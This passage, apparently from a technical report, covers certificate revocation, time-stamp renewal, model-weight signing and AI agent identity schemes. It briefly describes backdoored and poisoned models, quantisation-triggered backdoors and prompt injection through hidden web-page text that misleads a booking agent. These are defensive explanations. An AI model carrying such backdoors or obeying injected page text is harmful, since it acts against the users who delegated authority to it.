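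Some customers, including telecommunications, cloud and healthcare companies, said they couldn't replace their certificates by the deadline without interrupting critical services. Alegeus, which processes payments for health benefits, obtained a court order that temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert extended the deadline to 3 August for customers in such circumstances.

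A 24-hour revocation deadline is harsh for a missing underscore, and extending it probably prevented real harm. But the customers who needed the extension would have been no faster if someone had stolen DigiCert's key. The incident showed which of them replaced certificates by hand or needed weeks of approvals to change anything. Mozilla has since required CAs to maintain a plan for mass revocation and test it every year.

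### The Nikon revocation

In these cases the main difficulty was replacing certificates in time. Nikon acted within weeks, and the revocation still had little effect.

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera that let registered owners load a certificate and sign their pictures under the C2PA standard. Nikon (2025) said that owners would be able to prove that a Nikon camera had taken a photo. Eight days later the company confirmed a flaw, found by the photographer Adam Horshack, through which the camera could be made to sign an image it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that he first did this with a picture from a camera that had no certificate, and later with an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

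The camera used a valid key to sign a false statement, without anyone having stolen a key or broken an algorithm. It would have done the same with a new key until Nikon fixed the firmware.

Nikon suspended the service, so no more cameras could get certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. Later in September, Nikon invalidated every certificate it had issued and told owners they could no longer use the signatures as proof of provenance.

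This should have made all the signatures fail, but PetaPixel found that the available checking tools didn't look up revocation by default. C2PA's software kit included code for the lookup, and when Horshack switched it on, his forged images failed. With the default settings they passed, and so could new pictures from any camera that still had its certificate. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to make the lookup the default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

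Nikon told customers that September that it would announce the service's resumption on its cloud site, but gave no date. Anyone who relies on a checking tool should test it on a revoked image with the default settings, because an earlier version may still be in use even if the developers have changed the default.

The revocation also invalidated the signatures on genuine photographs. Proving when they were signed couldn't help, because the flaw had existed since the service's first day and no cutoff date could separate reliable signatures from suspect ones.

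### Short lives instead of revocation

If verifiers don't reliably check for revocation, a CA can issue short-lived certificates. Verifiers already check the expiry date, and they can do so offline if their clocks are right. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in steps, from 398 days to 47.

The last two columns below assume that a server renews its certificate, with a new key, two thirds of the way through its life L. If a thief is equally likely to steal the key on any day of its use, the certificate has an average of 2L/3 left at the time of the theft. A device that loses its connection just before renewal has L/3 before its certificate expires.

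| Issued from | Longest life | Average time left to a thief | Time a device can miss renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 265 days | 133 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 133 days | 67 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 67 days | 33 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 31 days | 16 days |

Unlike revocation, this protection works even if nobody notices the theft. Frequent expiry also forces owners to automate renewal, since few will install certificates by hand eight or more times a year. With automation, DigiCert's customers could have met a 24-hour deadline to replace their certificates. But if the renewal program keeps the same key, the protection against theft is lost, because the thief can use the stolen key with the new certificate, which is public.

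Thirty-one days is still a long time for a thief to have a usable key, so Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days. These leave two days to repair a failed renewal, and a longer CA outage would start to take customers' sites down. Shorter lifetimes reduce the risk from stolen keys but make sites depend more on the CA's reliability, so a scheme that uses them should have a second CA ready.

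Short-lived certificates cause the most trouble for devices that are rarely online. A photographer who spends three weeks offline could return with a camera that stopped signing on the sixteenth day, when its certificate expired. The maker could load a series of one-week certificates in advance, but a thief who took the camera would get them all. It could instead issue a one-year certificate, but would then depend on verifiers to check whether it had been revoked. For cameras, certificates that last several months, with a mandatory revocation check, seem the better compromise. An AI agent is normally online whenever it works, so its credentials can last for hours or less.

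Shorter certificate lifetimes don't help with root keys. A root's certificate typically lasts for decades, and verifiers trust the copy on their own list. The 47-day limit covers only website certificates from public CAs, so it doesn't apply to file signing.

### A rehearsal checklist

A consortium can practise most of a recovery in advance. It should do so before launch and then at least once a year, with one of the exercises unannounced.

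1. **List every copy of the trust anchor and who updates it.** Include copies inside apps, routers and installation packages. An anchor without a named person behind it fails the exercise.
2. **Switch a test group to the spare root key.** Distribute the spare well in advance and store its private half apart from the current one. Every supported verifier should accept a file signed under it.
3. **Install the oldest supported version from scratch.** It should learn the new anchor and refuse the revoked one, even though it was switched off during the change.
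4. **Sign a sample with each signing device before publishing a new key.** Have separate software verify the samples, then trigger a false alarm and time how long it takes a person to respond.
5. **Revoke a test certificate.** Try a file signed under it in every common verifier, with default settings. Then block the revocation service and try again, because accepting the file when no answer arrives is also a failure.
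6. **Replace every signer's certificate within the deadline, starting on a Friday evening.** Record who can't do it and why. Those signers need automation or a backup credential before the next exercise.
7. **Load the renewal service with a quarter of all users in one day.** Decide in advance who goes first if it can't cope.
8. **Disconnect a device for longer than its renewal margin.** It should warn its owner before it stops signing, and recover without a visit to the factory.
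9. **Write down what would make the consortium pause, postpone or reverse a change.** Measure in affected users where possible, not in devices, and name the person who decides.
10. **Keep watching for three months after revoking the old key.** Compare the load on shared services with the level before the change, and have a way to contact whoever is causing a surge.

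## Keeping old signatures verifiable

Once verifiers stop accepting an old algorithm, they reject genuine files signed with it years earlier along with new forgeries. Courts, archives and software users may still need those files. What they can conclude from an old signature depends on which part of it failed and whether anyone can prove when it was made.

### What a broken signature still shows

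If attackers can forge signatures made with an algorithm, a valid signature no longer shows who made it. A forger in 2031 could sign a new contract in another company's name and date it 2024.

A hash collision does less damage, because a stranger who finds an old SHA-1 signature can't reuse it on a new document. But whoever drafted a signed contract could have kept a second version with the same digest. Proof that the signature existed before collisions were feasible rules this out.

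Attackers can backdate signatures even when the algorithm isn't broken. Windows 10 began requiring Microsoft's own signature on new kernel drivers, which run with the operating system's full privileges, but it made an exception for older certificates. Cisco Talos' *Old certificate, new signature* describes attackers who used open-source tools to forge the signing date on new drivers. They signed the drivers with unrevoked certificates that had expired or been issued before 29 July 2015. In April 2026, Microsoft stopped trusting drivers from the old signing programme by default, and it now allows only those on an explicit list (Waxman, 2026, *Advancing Windows driver security*).

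### A time-stamp and its renewal

To get a trusted time-stamp, the owner of a signed file sends a digest of the signature to a time-stamping service. The service adds the time and signs the digest and the time together. If ECDSA breaks later, a verifier can still tell that the signature was made before the break.

This works only while the time-stamp itself is hard to forge. An attacker who can forge the service's signature can put any date on a time-stamp. An attacker who can find collisions in the time-stamp's hash function can get a time-stamp for one file and use it for another prepared at the same time. *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI); Cryptographic Suites* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, therefore sets two conditions for relying on a time-stamp when a signer's key becomes weak. The time-stamp must use recommended algorithms, and the service must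 have issued it while the signer's algorithm was still at least tolerated.

The remedy is to renew the time-stamp before its algorithm fails, by getting a new one that covers the old one. Here is an example:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | An author signs a file with ECDSA, and a service time-stamps the signature with RSA |
| 2027 | An archive gets a second time-stamp, signed with the hash-based SLH-DSA, over the file, the signature and the first time-stamp |
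| 2030 | Attackers can forge both ECDSA and RSA |
| 2035 | A verifier checks the file |

The verifier works backwards:

1. SLH-DSA is still sound in 2035, so the second time-stamp is genuine and everything it covers existed in 2027.
2. Nobody could forge RSA in 2027, so the first time-stamp is genuine and the ECDSA signature existed in 2024.
3. Nobody could forge ECDSA in 2024, so the holder of the author's key made the signature. The archive must also have kept the certificate and revocation records from 2024, which show whose key it was and that it was valid.

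Without the renewal, the verifier can't tell whether the RSA time-stamp dates from 2024 or from last week. The ECDSA signature could be just as recent, so the verifier also no longer has proof that the author signed the file.

The archive can't safely wait for news of a break, because the first attackers may keep it secret. If someone had been able to forge RSA signatures since 2026, the renewal would prove only that the ECDSA signature existed by 2027. The author's signature would still count, because ECDSA was still secure then, but the archive could no longer prove the 2024 date. If both algorithms had secretly failed by 2026, the renewal would have come too late to show that the author's signature was genuine.

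This risk is no longer hypothetical, because Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the dates of their discoveries. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) recommends keeping at least two separate sets of evidence that use different hash functions and time-stamping services with different signature algorithms.

### One time-stamp for a million files

Gondrom and colleagues wrote the internet standard for evidence records (RFC 4998), which let an archive cover many files with one time-stamp. The archive builds a hash tree like the one behind Merkle Tree Certificates and has the root time-stamped. With one hash for each file and one for each pairing, a million files take

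1,000,000 + 999,999 = 1,999,999 hashes

The proof for one file needs 20 neighbouring hashes, as it does for a certificate, because log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. Under the standard, the proof also includes the file's own hash, so it contains 21 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256, plus the shared time-stamp. The archive can later delete some files without affecting the proofs for the others.

The work needed to renew a time-stamp depends on which algorithm has weakened. If it is the time-stamp's signature algorithm, the archive hashes the old time-stamp and gets a new time-stamp on that hash, without opening any of the million files. An archive that time-stamped its files individually can collect all the old time-stamps in a new hash tree and renew them together.

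If the hash function used in the tree weakens, the archive has to read every file again. It hashes each file with a new function, hashes the file's existing evidence, hashes the two results together, and builds a new tree. For a million three-megabyte photographs, that takes about four million hashes, but most of the time is spent reading the files. The photographs take up 3 terabytes, which a system reading 500 megabytes a second can read in 100 minutes. At the same speed, 500 terabytes of model weights would take eleven and a half days.

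Current threats are to RSA and elliptic curves, so most archives need only renew their time-stamps. ETSI recommends hash-based or hybrid signatures for the new time-stamps. For files that must last more than 20 years, it also recommends SHA-384 or another hash function with a larger security margin than SHA-256. No known attack on SHA-256 makes that change urgent.

### Long-term signature formats

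The European formats for signed PDF, XML and CMS files can store the evidence inside the document. ETSI (2018) describes how software creates each of the four classes of signature. The first class contains only the signature, and the second adds a time-stamp. The third adds the certificates and revocation records that a verifier will need if the certificate authority has closed. The fourth adds an archive time-stamp over everything, which the holder can renew. A third-class signature can still be verified after the signer's algorithm is broken, but it needs the archive time-stamp to remain verifiable once the algorithm used for its first time-stamp is also broken.

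ETSI also suggests cut-off dates for old algorithms, which validation software can apply automatically. By default, a verifier should accept a SHA-1 signature only with proof that it existed before August 2012, and a signature from a 1,024-bit RSA key only with proof that it existed before October 2019. The June 2026 edition still recommends P-256 without an end date. That will probably have to change after this month's disclosures.

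### Logs with witnesses

A transparency log can prove that a signed file existed by a certain date, even after every signature algorithm then in use has been broken. The signer submits a digest of the signed file. The log adds it to a hash tree and regularly publishes a new root. Independent witnesses check that each new tree contains all of the previous one and keep a dated copy of the root. In 2035, the file's holder can show the path from the file to a root from 2024, and the witnesses can confirm they had that root in 2024.

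Witnesses usually sign the roots too, but a forger could fake those signatures once the signature scheme is broken, so proof of the date has to come from the witnesses' stored copies. Storing one 32-byte root an hour for 20 years takes only 5.6 megabytes. A newspaper can also serve as a witness. In 1995 the time-stamping company Surety began printing a digest in the *New York Times* every week, and a forger would have to alter the copies in every library. If nobody outside the company running a log has kept its roots, verifiers have to trust that company about the date.

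### Signing again

If nobody renewed the evidence in time, the signer can check the file and sign it again with a new algorithm. The new signature proves that the signer vouches for the file now, not that it did so in 2024. A developer can do this for a model if it has kept a copy it trusts.

The new signature also has to reach everyone who has the file. In 2012 Microsoft discovered that it had time-stamped some of its software with faulty certificates, so the signatures would fail when the signing keys expired, in some cases within months. In *Security Advisory 2749655 and timestamping* (2012), Microsoft promised to re-sign and redistribute every affected file, starting with four security updates. It also changed how Windows checked signatures, because it could not expect to replace every copy in time.

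| Remedy | Main cost | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed time-stamp | A new time-stamp before each algorithm fails | The services were honest, and every renewal came in time |
| Evidence record | Rereading every file if the hash function weakens | The same, and nobody has changed the files, even to convert their format |
| Long-term format | Larger documents, and software that can renew them | The same, and someone renews the copy that is later needed |
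| Witnessed log | An entry for each file, and witnesses who stay for decades | The hash function is sound, and enough honest witnesses kept their copies |
| New signature | Finding the signer and replacing the copies | The signer can tell its own file from a forgery |

### What happened to programs signed with SHA-1

Software publishers time-stamp their programs so that the signatures stay valid after their certificates expire. According to Microsoft's *SHA-1 Code Signing Deprecation in Windows beginning January 1, 2016*, Windows would stop trusting SHA-1-signed code time-stamped after that date. *SHA-1 Certificates Blocked By Authenticode* (2016) explains that if a file had no time-stamp, Windows used the current date, so the file failed however old it was. The errors surprised developers, partly because the file's Properties window still described the signature as OK.

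Microsoft originally planned that from 2017 Windows would ignore SHA-1 time-stamps, according to a rule quoted in SSL247's *Code Signing Certificates*. This would have ended reliance on a weak hash function, but it would also have affected old programs whose publishers no longer existed. In November 2016 Microsoft stopped marking some SHA-1-signed files as untrusted (Microsoft, 2016). Its later plan, *Windows Enforcement of SHA1 Certificates*, lists SHA-1 certificates for code signing and time-stamping as "unaffected".

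Java now treats program files signed with SHA-1 as unsigned unless they have a time-stamp from before 1 January 2019 (OpenJDK's *JDK-8274081*). OpenJDK's *Disable SHA-1 Signed JARs* explains that a full ban risked breaking time-stamped code still in use. The time-stamp may itself use SHA-1. Allowing this is defensible against collisions, because an attacker would have needed a time-stamping service to sign one of two prepared inputs before 2019. But if RSA broke, a forger could put a 2018 time-stamp on new malware, and Java would have to drop the exception.

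Files signed with MD5 got no such exception. Oracle, which owns Java, planned to treat them all as unsigned from April 2017, three months later than it first intended. SecurityWeek reported that developers had to re-sign them.

The cut-off dates also differ. A program signed with SHA-1 and time-stamped in 2015 passes Java's rule but fails ETSI's default. A consortium should publish one date for each retired algorithm, so that a file doesn't pass in one verifier and fail in another.

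### Estonia's old documents

Estonia tried to time-stamp documents that were already on people's computers. Its older document format, DDOC, used SHA-1. In June 2017, four months after the first public SHA-1 collision, the government added a program called TeRa to its identity card software. TeRa searched the user's computer for documents in DDOC and another old format and time-stamped them. The Information System Authority's *Next version ID card software will introduce several significant changes* says that TeRa was meant to last a year, but it continued until September 2020 because of demand.

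In July 2021 the card software began labelling DDOC signatures "valid (with a warning)" unless the document was time-stamped before 1 July 2018, according to the Information System Authority's *The new version of the ID card software will change the status* (2021). By that rule, documents that TeRa time-stamped in its last two years also get the warning.

The original signatures were a poor substitute for these time-stamps. *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme* (Mets and Parsovs, 2019) found that Estonian signatures did not reliably prove when someone had signed a document, although many lawyers and technologists believed they did.

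### Files nobody knows about

TeRa could find documents only on computers whose owners ran it. It missed those on forgotten memory sticks, in old email and on the computers of people who had died. Nobody can renew the evidence for a file they don't know exists, and a file's importance may become clear only after the algorithm has failed.

Logging every file when it is signed would avoid much of this problem. The log's operator and witnesses can preserve the roots without knowing where the files are, and anyone who later finds a file can hash it and look for its entry. A scheme should therefore log files by default rather than leave logging to their owners, unless the signer has a reason to keep a file's existence private.

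The log doesn't have the files, so it can't compute new digests if its hash function fails. Recording a second digest from a different family of hash functions, such as SHA3-256 beside SHA-256, prepares for that failure and adds only 32 bytes per file.

Files signed before the log existed still depend on their owners to keep the signatures verifiable, but owners can time-stamp the files without sorting them first. A photographer with 50,000 old pictures can cover them all with one hash tree and one time-stamp.

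## Applying the steps to model weights

Developers store a model's signature in a small separate file, so they can replace it later without changing the weights. This makes model signing easier to migrate than most schemes. But few people check the signatures yet, so a new algorithm would cause little disruption but also add little protection.

### From a folder of files to one signature

A published model is a folder. Besides the weights, it contains configuration files and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model works with. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, OMS covers the whole folder with one signature:

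1. The signing program hashes every file, normally with SHA-256. It can split very large files and hash the pieces separately.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, written in a standard format for claims about software.
3. It signs the manifest and puts the manifest and signature together in an envelope.
4. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate chain, and saves the result as a "bundle", by default in a file called model.sig.

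A verifier checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows the check failing after one configuration file is deleted from a signed model.

Signing each file separately would let someone mix genuine files from different versions. Hashing the folder as a single block would force users to download all of it to check any part. A manifest lets users check just the files they load.

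### Logins, certificates and plain keys

The simplest option is to sign with a plain key pair, but verifiers then need a trustworthy way to get the public key and to learn if the private key is stolen. A certificate, either from a certificate authority or self-issued, adds a name and an expiry date. With either option, the developer has to protect a private key for years. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the main signing tool, requires keys held in a hardware device to use the P-256, P-384 or P-521 curve, according to its instructions.

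By default, the tool uses Sigstore, which avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the tool generates a new key pair. Sigstore's CA, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to that login and expires after about ten minutes. The tool signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in the public log, Rekor, and discards the private key. An automated training system can do the same under its own identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate and proof of the log entry travel with the model, so users can check the model long after the certificate has expired.

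The verifier must specify which login and provider it expects, because anyone with a Google account can make a valid signature in their own name. It must also use the log entry or a timestamp to confirm that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

This month's *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw that defeated the time limit. In Ed25519, a signature (R, S) on a message M is valid under the public key A if

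S·B = R + H(R, A, M)·A

where B is a fixed point on the curve and H is a hash. Sigstore accepted a public key A that acts as the curve's zero. The last term then vanished, and with it the message, so one fixed signature was valid for every file. Since a time-stamp covers the signature, one obtained during the ten minutes was also valid for every file. An attacker with a single stolen login token could go on signing new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

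### What a valid signature leaves open

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that a valid signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The signature is still valid if someone poisoned the training data or the developer deliberately trained a backdoor into the model. Google (2025) likewise bases its assurances on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

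Users can't easily find a backdoor in a model themselves. According to OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), inspecting a model's weights doesn't reveal malicious behaviour, unlike inspecting ordinary software.

CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that after publication, an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older model from the same developer, whose signature is equally valid. The verifier should therefore check the model's name and version as well as the signature.

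### Fine-tuned and quantised copies

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so whoever does it has to sign the result. The same applies to quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to make the model smaller. People who run models on their own computers mostly use quantised copies, usually made by someone other than the developer.

The maker of a quantised copy can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that the copy was faithfully made from the developer's weights. An outsider could prove it by repeating the quantisation and getting an identical file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories on the large model hub Hugging Face that offer models in GGUF, a common format for quantised copies. None recorded enough about how its files were built to meet the paper's standard for repeating the process.

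Once Liu and Tsai supplied the small missing details, a compiler setting and the number format used for each part of the model, they exactly reproduced seven of eight files from four Qwen models on a PC processor. They could not recompute the calibration data that guides the quantisation, so makers need to publish it.

If weights aren't reproduced exactly, tampering can pass as small differences between compilers. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small, evenly scattered edits could have gone unnoticed this way. Even exact reproduction can't detect an attack in which the developer prepares weights that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised. Researchers have demonstrated this attack.

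Replacing the developer's signature with a post-quantum one therefore does little for users of quantised copies. The makers of those copies also need to sign them, along with the hash of the original weights and the quantisation settings.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's AI/ML working group (2026) reported that IBM and the model developer Cohere had adopted model signing by early 2026, but integration with more hubs was still on the group's roadmap. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's hub, Kaggle, as another adopter, but describes a prototype. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists several kinds of scanning, including malware scanning, among Hugging Face's security measures.

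No one has published the share of popular models that carry an OMS signature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but before OMS existed. A planner could estimate the share by searching the thousand most-downloaded models for signature bundles.

There is also no evidence that any widely used loading program checks signatures by default. NVIDIA's users have to install the tool, download the signature and run the check themselves. They also fetch NVIDIA's certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace both. Keeping a copy of the certificate from an earlier visit reduces this risk.

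Companies that run models on servers are in a similar position. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that checking downloaded models there "remains manual", and proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used platform for running models. In the proposed strict mode, KServe would refuse to start a model if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the check itself failed. If KServe accepted models without signatures, an attacker who controls the storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature.

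### What happened to signatures on Python packages

The nearest precedent is PyPI, the public registry for Python software. For years, authors could upload PGP signatures, which rely on an old system where people manage their own keys. PyPI stopped accepting these signatures in May 2023. A commonly cited audit from that month, worth checking against the original, found that users could meaningfully verify signatures from only about a third of the keys in recent use. For many of the others, the public key wasn't on the major key servers.

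The replacement starts with the upload. In April 2023 PyPI introduced "trusted publishing", in which an automated build system proves its identity to PyPI with a short-lived login token instead of a stored password. In November 2024 it added attestations, signed statements identifying the publisher that uploaded a file. PyPI's standard upload tool for GitHub now creates an attestation by default for projects that use trusted publishing (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*), so authors don't have to keep a signing key or remember an extra step.

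Attestations soon proved useful in an investigation. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular machine-learning package. The first versions came from the project's own build system and had valid attestations. Later versions were uploaded with a stolen token and had none. The attestations didn't stop either attack, but this difference helped investigators distinguish the two routes.

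Kaggle's prototype copies the convenient part of this design. The hub signs each model during upload, in the uploader's name, and displays the result. But the hub also confirms the uploader's login, so a compromised hub could sign models in anyone's name. The uploader could discover this from Sigstore's log, but only if they checked it.

### Replacing the algorithm

The earlier calculations assumed that weights stay in use for ten years. The file-signing consortium in the worked estimate needed nine and a half years to replace its algorithm, but model signing could be faster. Verifiers are mostly software that users can update, and Sigstore's certificates expire after ten minutes, so there is no long wait for old ones to expire. If specifications still take two years and delays still add a year and a half, but verifiers and signers take one year each, the migration would take five and a half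 years. If it began now, it would end in mid-2032.

Developers who hold their own keys can already move from P-256 to P-384. Signing with ML-DSA won't be possible until Sigstore's registry and the verifiers support it. Sigstore must also replace the keys of its own CA and log.

A hub is in the best position to refuse unsigned models. It can offer to sign models at upload, so it would lose few uploaders by requiring signatures. A company can apply the same rule to the models it runs. The maker of a loading program would find it harder to require signatures, because most existing models would probably stop loading and users could switch to a less strict program.

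The hub can also manage the shutdown. It stores the bundles, so it can count how many use the old algorithm and contact their owners. If a developer no longer exists, the hub can check the old signature while it is still reliable, then sign the manifest with its own key and record the date of the check. After trial shutdowns, hubs and loading programs can refuse bundles that have only the old signature.

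Copies held offline need little work. A new bundle is valid for every exact copy of the files. Someone can therefore carry it into an isolated data centre on a memory stick, along with the new trust anchors and an updated verifier. If nobody will issue a new signature, the company should verify its copy before the algorithm fails and sign the manifest with its own key. Isolated sites already need their own keys or certificates, because they can't reach Sigstore's public services.

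### The cost for one terabyte

Hashing takes far longer than signing. In Kliukovkin's tests, a separate hashing pass over 140 gigabytes added 1,186 seconds to the download. At that rate, a terabyte takes

1,186 × 1,000 / 140 ≈ 8,470 seconds

or about 2 hours 21 minutes. The slow part was reading the disk. A 14-gigabyte model that still fitted in memory took only 13 seconds, equivalent to about 16 minutes per terabyte. Hashing the files as they download added less than 0.1% to the time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hash models directly on graphics processors, up to 269 times as fast as their comparison program on an ordinary processor.

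| Item | Time or size for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| Hash in a separate pass | 16 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Hash during download | under 0.1% extra time |
| Manifest | about 10,000 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 signature | 3,309 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 signature | 4,627 bytes |

The manifest figure assumes 200 bytes per entry and fifty files of 20 gigabytes each, the file size that Red Hat says Hugging Face recommends.

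To switch to ML-DSA, the developer only has to sign those 10,000 bytes again. The SHA-256 hashes in the manifest still identify the files, so nobody needs to read the weights. For a thousand such models, the manifests total 10 megabytes. Rehashing all the weights at the slower rate would take one server 98 days.

This shortcut is safe only if the manifest is genuine. The developer should check the manifest's old signature before the signature algorithm fails, or compare the manifest with a copy from its own records. If SHA-256 failed, the developer would have to reread all the weights, just as an archive would have to reread its files.

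### Whether unchecked signatures matter

Of the three AI uses, model signing looks the easiest to migrate. Most developers reach most users through a few hubs, which can supply new signatures without changing the weights. There are also few verifiers for now. If OMS required all verifiers to support ML-DSA before signature checking became common, it would avoid most of the wait for old software to be replaced, which slowed earlier migrations.

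A signature protects users only if someone checks it. If users accept unsigned models, an attacker can replace the weights and delete the signature bundle without breaking P-256. Automation won't necessarily solve this. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) found that AI assistants installing research software opened signatures, attestations or similar evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and checked none of it, and that the most expensive model opened nothing in its 50 trials. It recommends building the check into the software that runs the assistant, since a better model didn't help.

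Nesbitt (2026) argues in *Signing is for the bad days* that signatures seem pointless only until someone tampers with a build server or a download site. Many projects already record the hash of each package they use, but a matching hash shows only that the package hasn't changed since the project first recorded it, and the package may have been malicious from the start.

The Ultralytics case supports part of this reply, since the attestations helped investigators even though they didn't stop the attacks. But preventing an attack requires a verifier that rejects files that fail its checks. Spending money on making hubs and loading programs check signatures by default would therefore protect more people than switching to ML-DSA early, provided the new checks can handle ML-DSA from the start.

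### Claims about training data and outputs

CoSAI wants developers to sign more than the list of files. They could also sign statements about how they made a model, what data they used, and properties such as its score on a test. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, GitHub user ralphbean notes that these statements can use the same formats as the OMS signature. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that users currently have to take the description published with a model at face value, and nothing stops the publisher from lying. Signing would not prevent false statements, but it would make them easier to trace to their author.

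Training data is harder to sign because developers combine sources and shuffle them. Gan and Ghodsi attach a hash to each item. One of the methods they support then adds the hashes together:

total = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here M₁ to Mₖ are the items, h is a hash function that outputs a list of numbers, and q is a fixed limit at which each number wraps around. A computer can process the items in any order, and someone who adds or removes an item doesn't need to rehash the others. This proves which data a provider supplied, but not that the developer trained on it. The training system would have to sign a separate statement for that.

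Liu and Tsai cite research on verifying the computation a model performs when it answers, including with cryptographic proofs. Such methods could show that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which a signature on the weight files cannot.

Each added statement is another signature to replace in the next migration. The AI/ML working group worries that a model could have more metadata files than components, and has proposed storing all its statements in one file. A single file would also make it easier to find every signature that needs replacing.

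## Applying the steps to AI agents

A developer can distribute the same model signature for years, whereas an agent signs new messages all day. Most of the agent's signatures stop mattering within minutes, so they are easy to replace. The operators' keys, the lists of approved agents and the software that checks signatures last much longer. But few websites depend on agent signatures yet, so the designers of agent-signing schemes can still settle the rules on algorithms with little disruption.

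### Four questions about an agent

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to book a hotel room for up to $200. The hotel's website may want to know:

1. Which software is running?
2. Who operates it?
3. For whom does it act?
4. What may it do?

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, focus on the last two. They want the hotel to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. They think this needn't differ much from letting an app read your calendar, though agents' autonomy calls for more care.

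Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, focus more on telling agents apart. An ID could help investigators after an incident, or let someone stop the one agent causing harm, as an operating system can stop a single process. They expect services to drive adoption by requiring IDs, but acknowledge that this is harder for a service that also deals with people and ordinary programs. The picture agency that had to keep accepting unsigned photographs had the same problem. They also warn that attackers could steal IDs, or use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

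Answering one question doesn't answer the others. A signature from the assistant's operator doesn't prove that Alice wanted a room. It also doesn't show which model the assistant runs, because the signed weights stay on the operator's server.

### The schemes and how far they have got

Web Bot Auth is a draft IETF protocol in which a bot or agent signs its web requests and its operator publishes the matching public key at a web address. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, the general standard for signing web requests.

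According to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), standards bodies have mostly treated agents as workloads (running programs) rather than users. SPIFFE, which many companies already use internally, gives each running program a name and a short-lived certificate or token. The IETF's WIMSE group is working on credentials for programs that call each other across systems. A draft by Salowey and Sheffer has those programs sign their HTTP requests.

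OAuth handles permission. Alice logs in to her hotel account and approves what the assistant may do, and the hotel's login server gives the assistant an access token that lists those permissions and soon expires. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools, also uses OAuth. *AI Identity* points out that a valid token doesn't stop an attacker from misleading the agent that holds it. For example, hidden text on a web page might trick the assistant into booking the wrong hotel using the permission Alice gave it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also raises the problems of consent fatigue, in which people face too many approval requests, and of agents passing their tasks to other agents.

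IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard way to describe an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The operator writes the description, so its contents are only claims. A registry lists the addresses of such descriptions or keys.

Google's AP2 payment protocol uses signed "mandates", which can specify the agent, the permitted payees, a spending limit and a validity period. Visa has a separate scheme based on HTTP Message Signatures.

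| Scheme | Software | Operator | For whom | What it may do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | no | a web address only | no | no | early use, first working-group draft |
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | yes | yes, within a company | no | no | SPIFFE in use, WIMSE in draft |
| OAuth, including MCP | registered name | sometimes | yes | yes | in wide use |
| Agent descriptions | claimed | claimed | no | claimed purpose | draft |
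| AP2 mandates | agent's name | no | yes | yes, for payments | early versions |

Companies began using Web Bot Auth before the standard was ready. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agents' requests and Amazon's AgentCore platform signs by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which all handle traffic for other companies' websites, verify the signatures. Google was testing the protocol with some agents in May (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Web Bot Auth*, 2026). Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests around 12 October, though few carried a signature by the end of the month. The IETF group was due to submit its main specifications in April, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, but adopted its first draft only in September.

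NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is a draft concept paper for a project on the subject. It drew more than 600 formal responses. The programme for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still listed "next steps".

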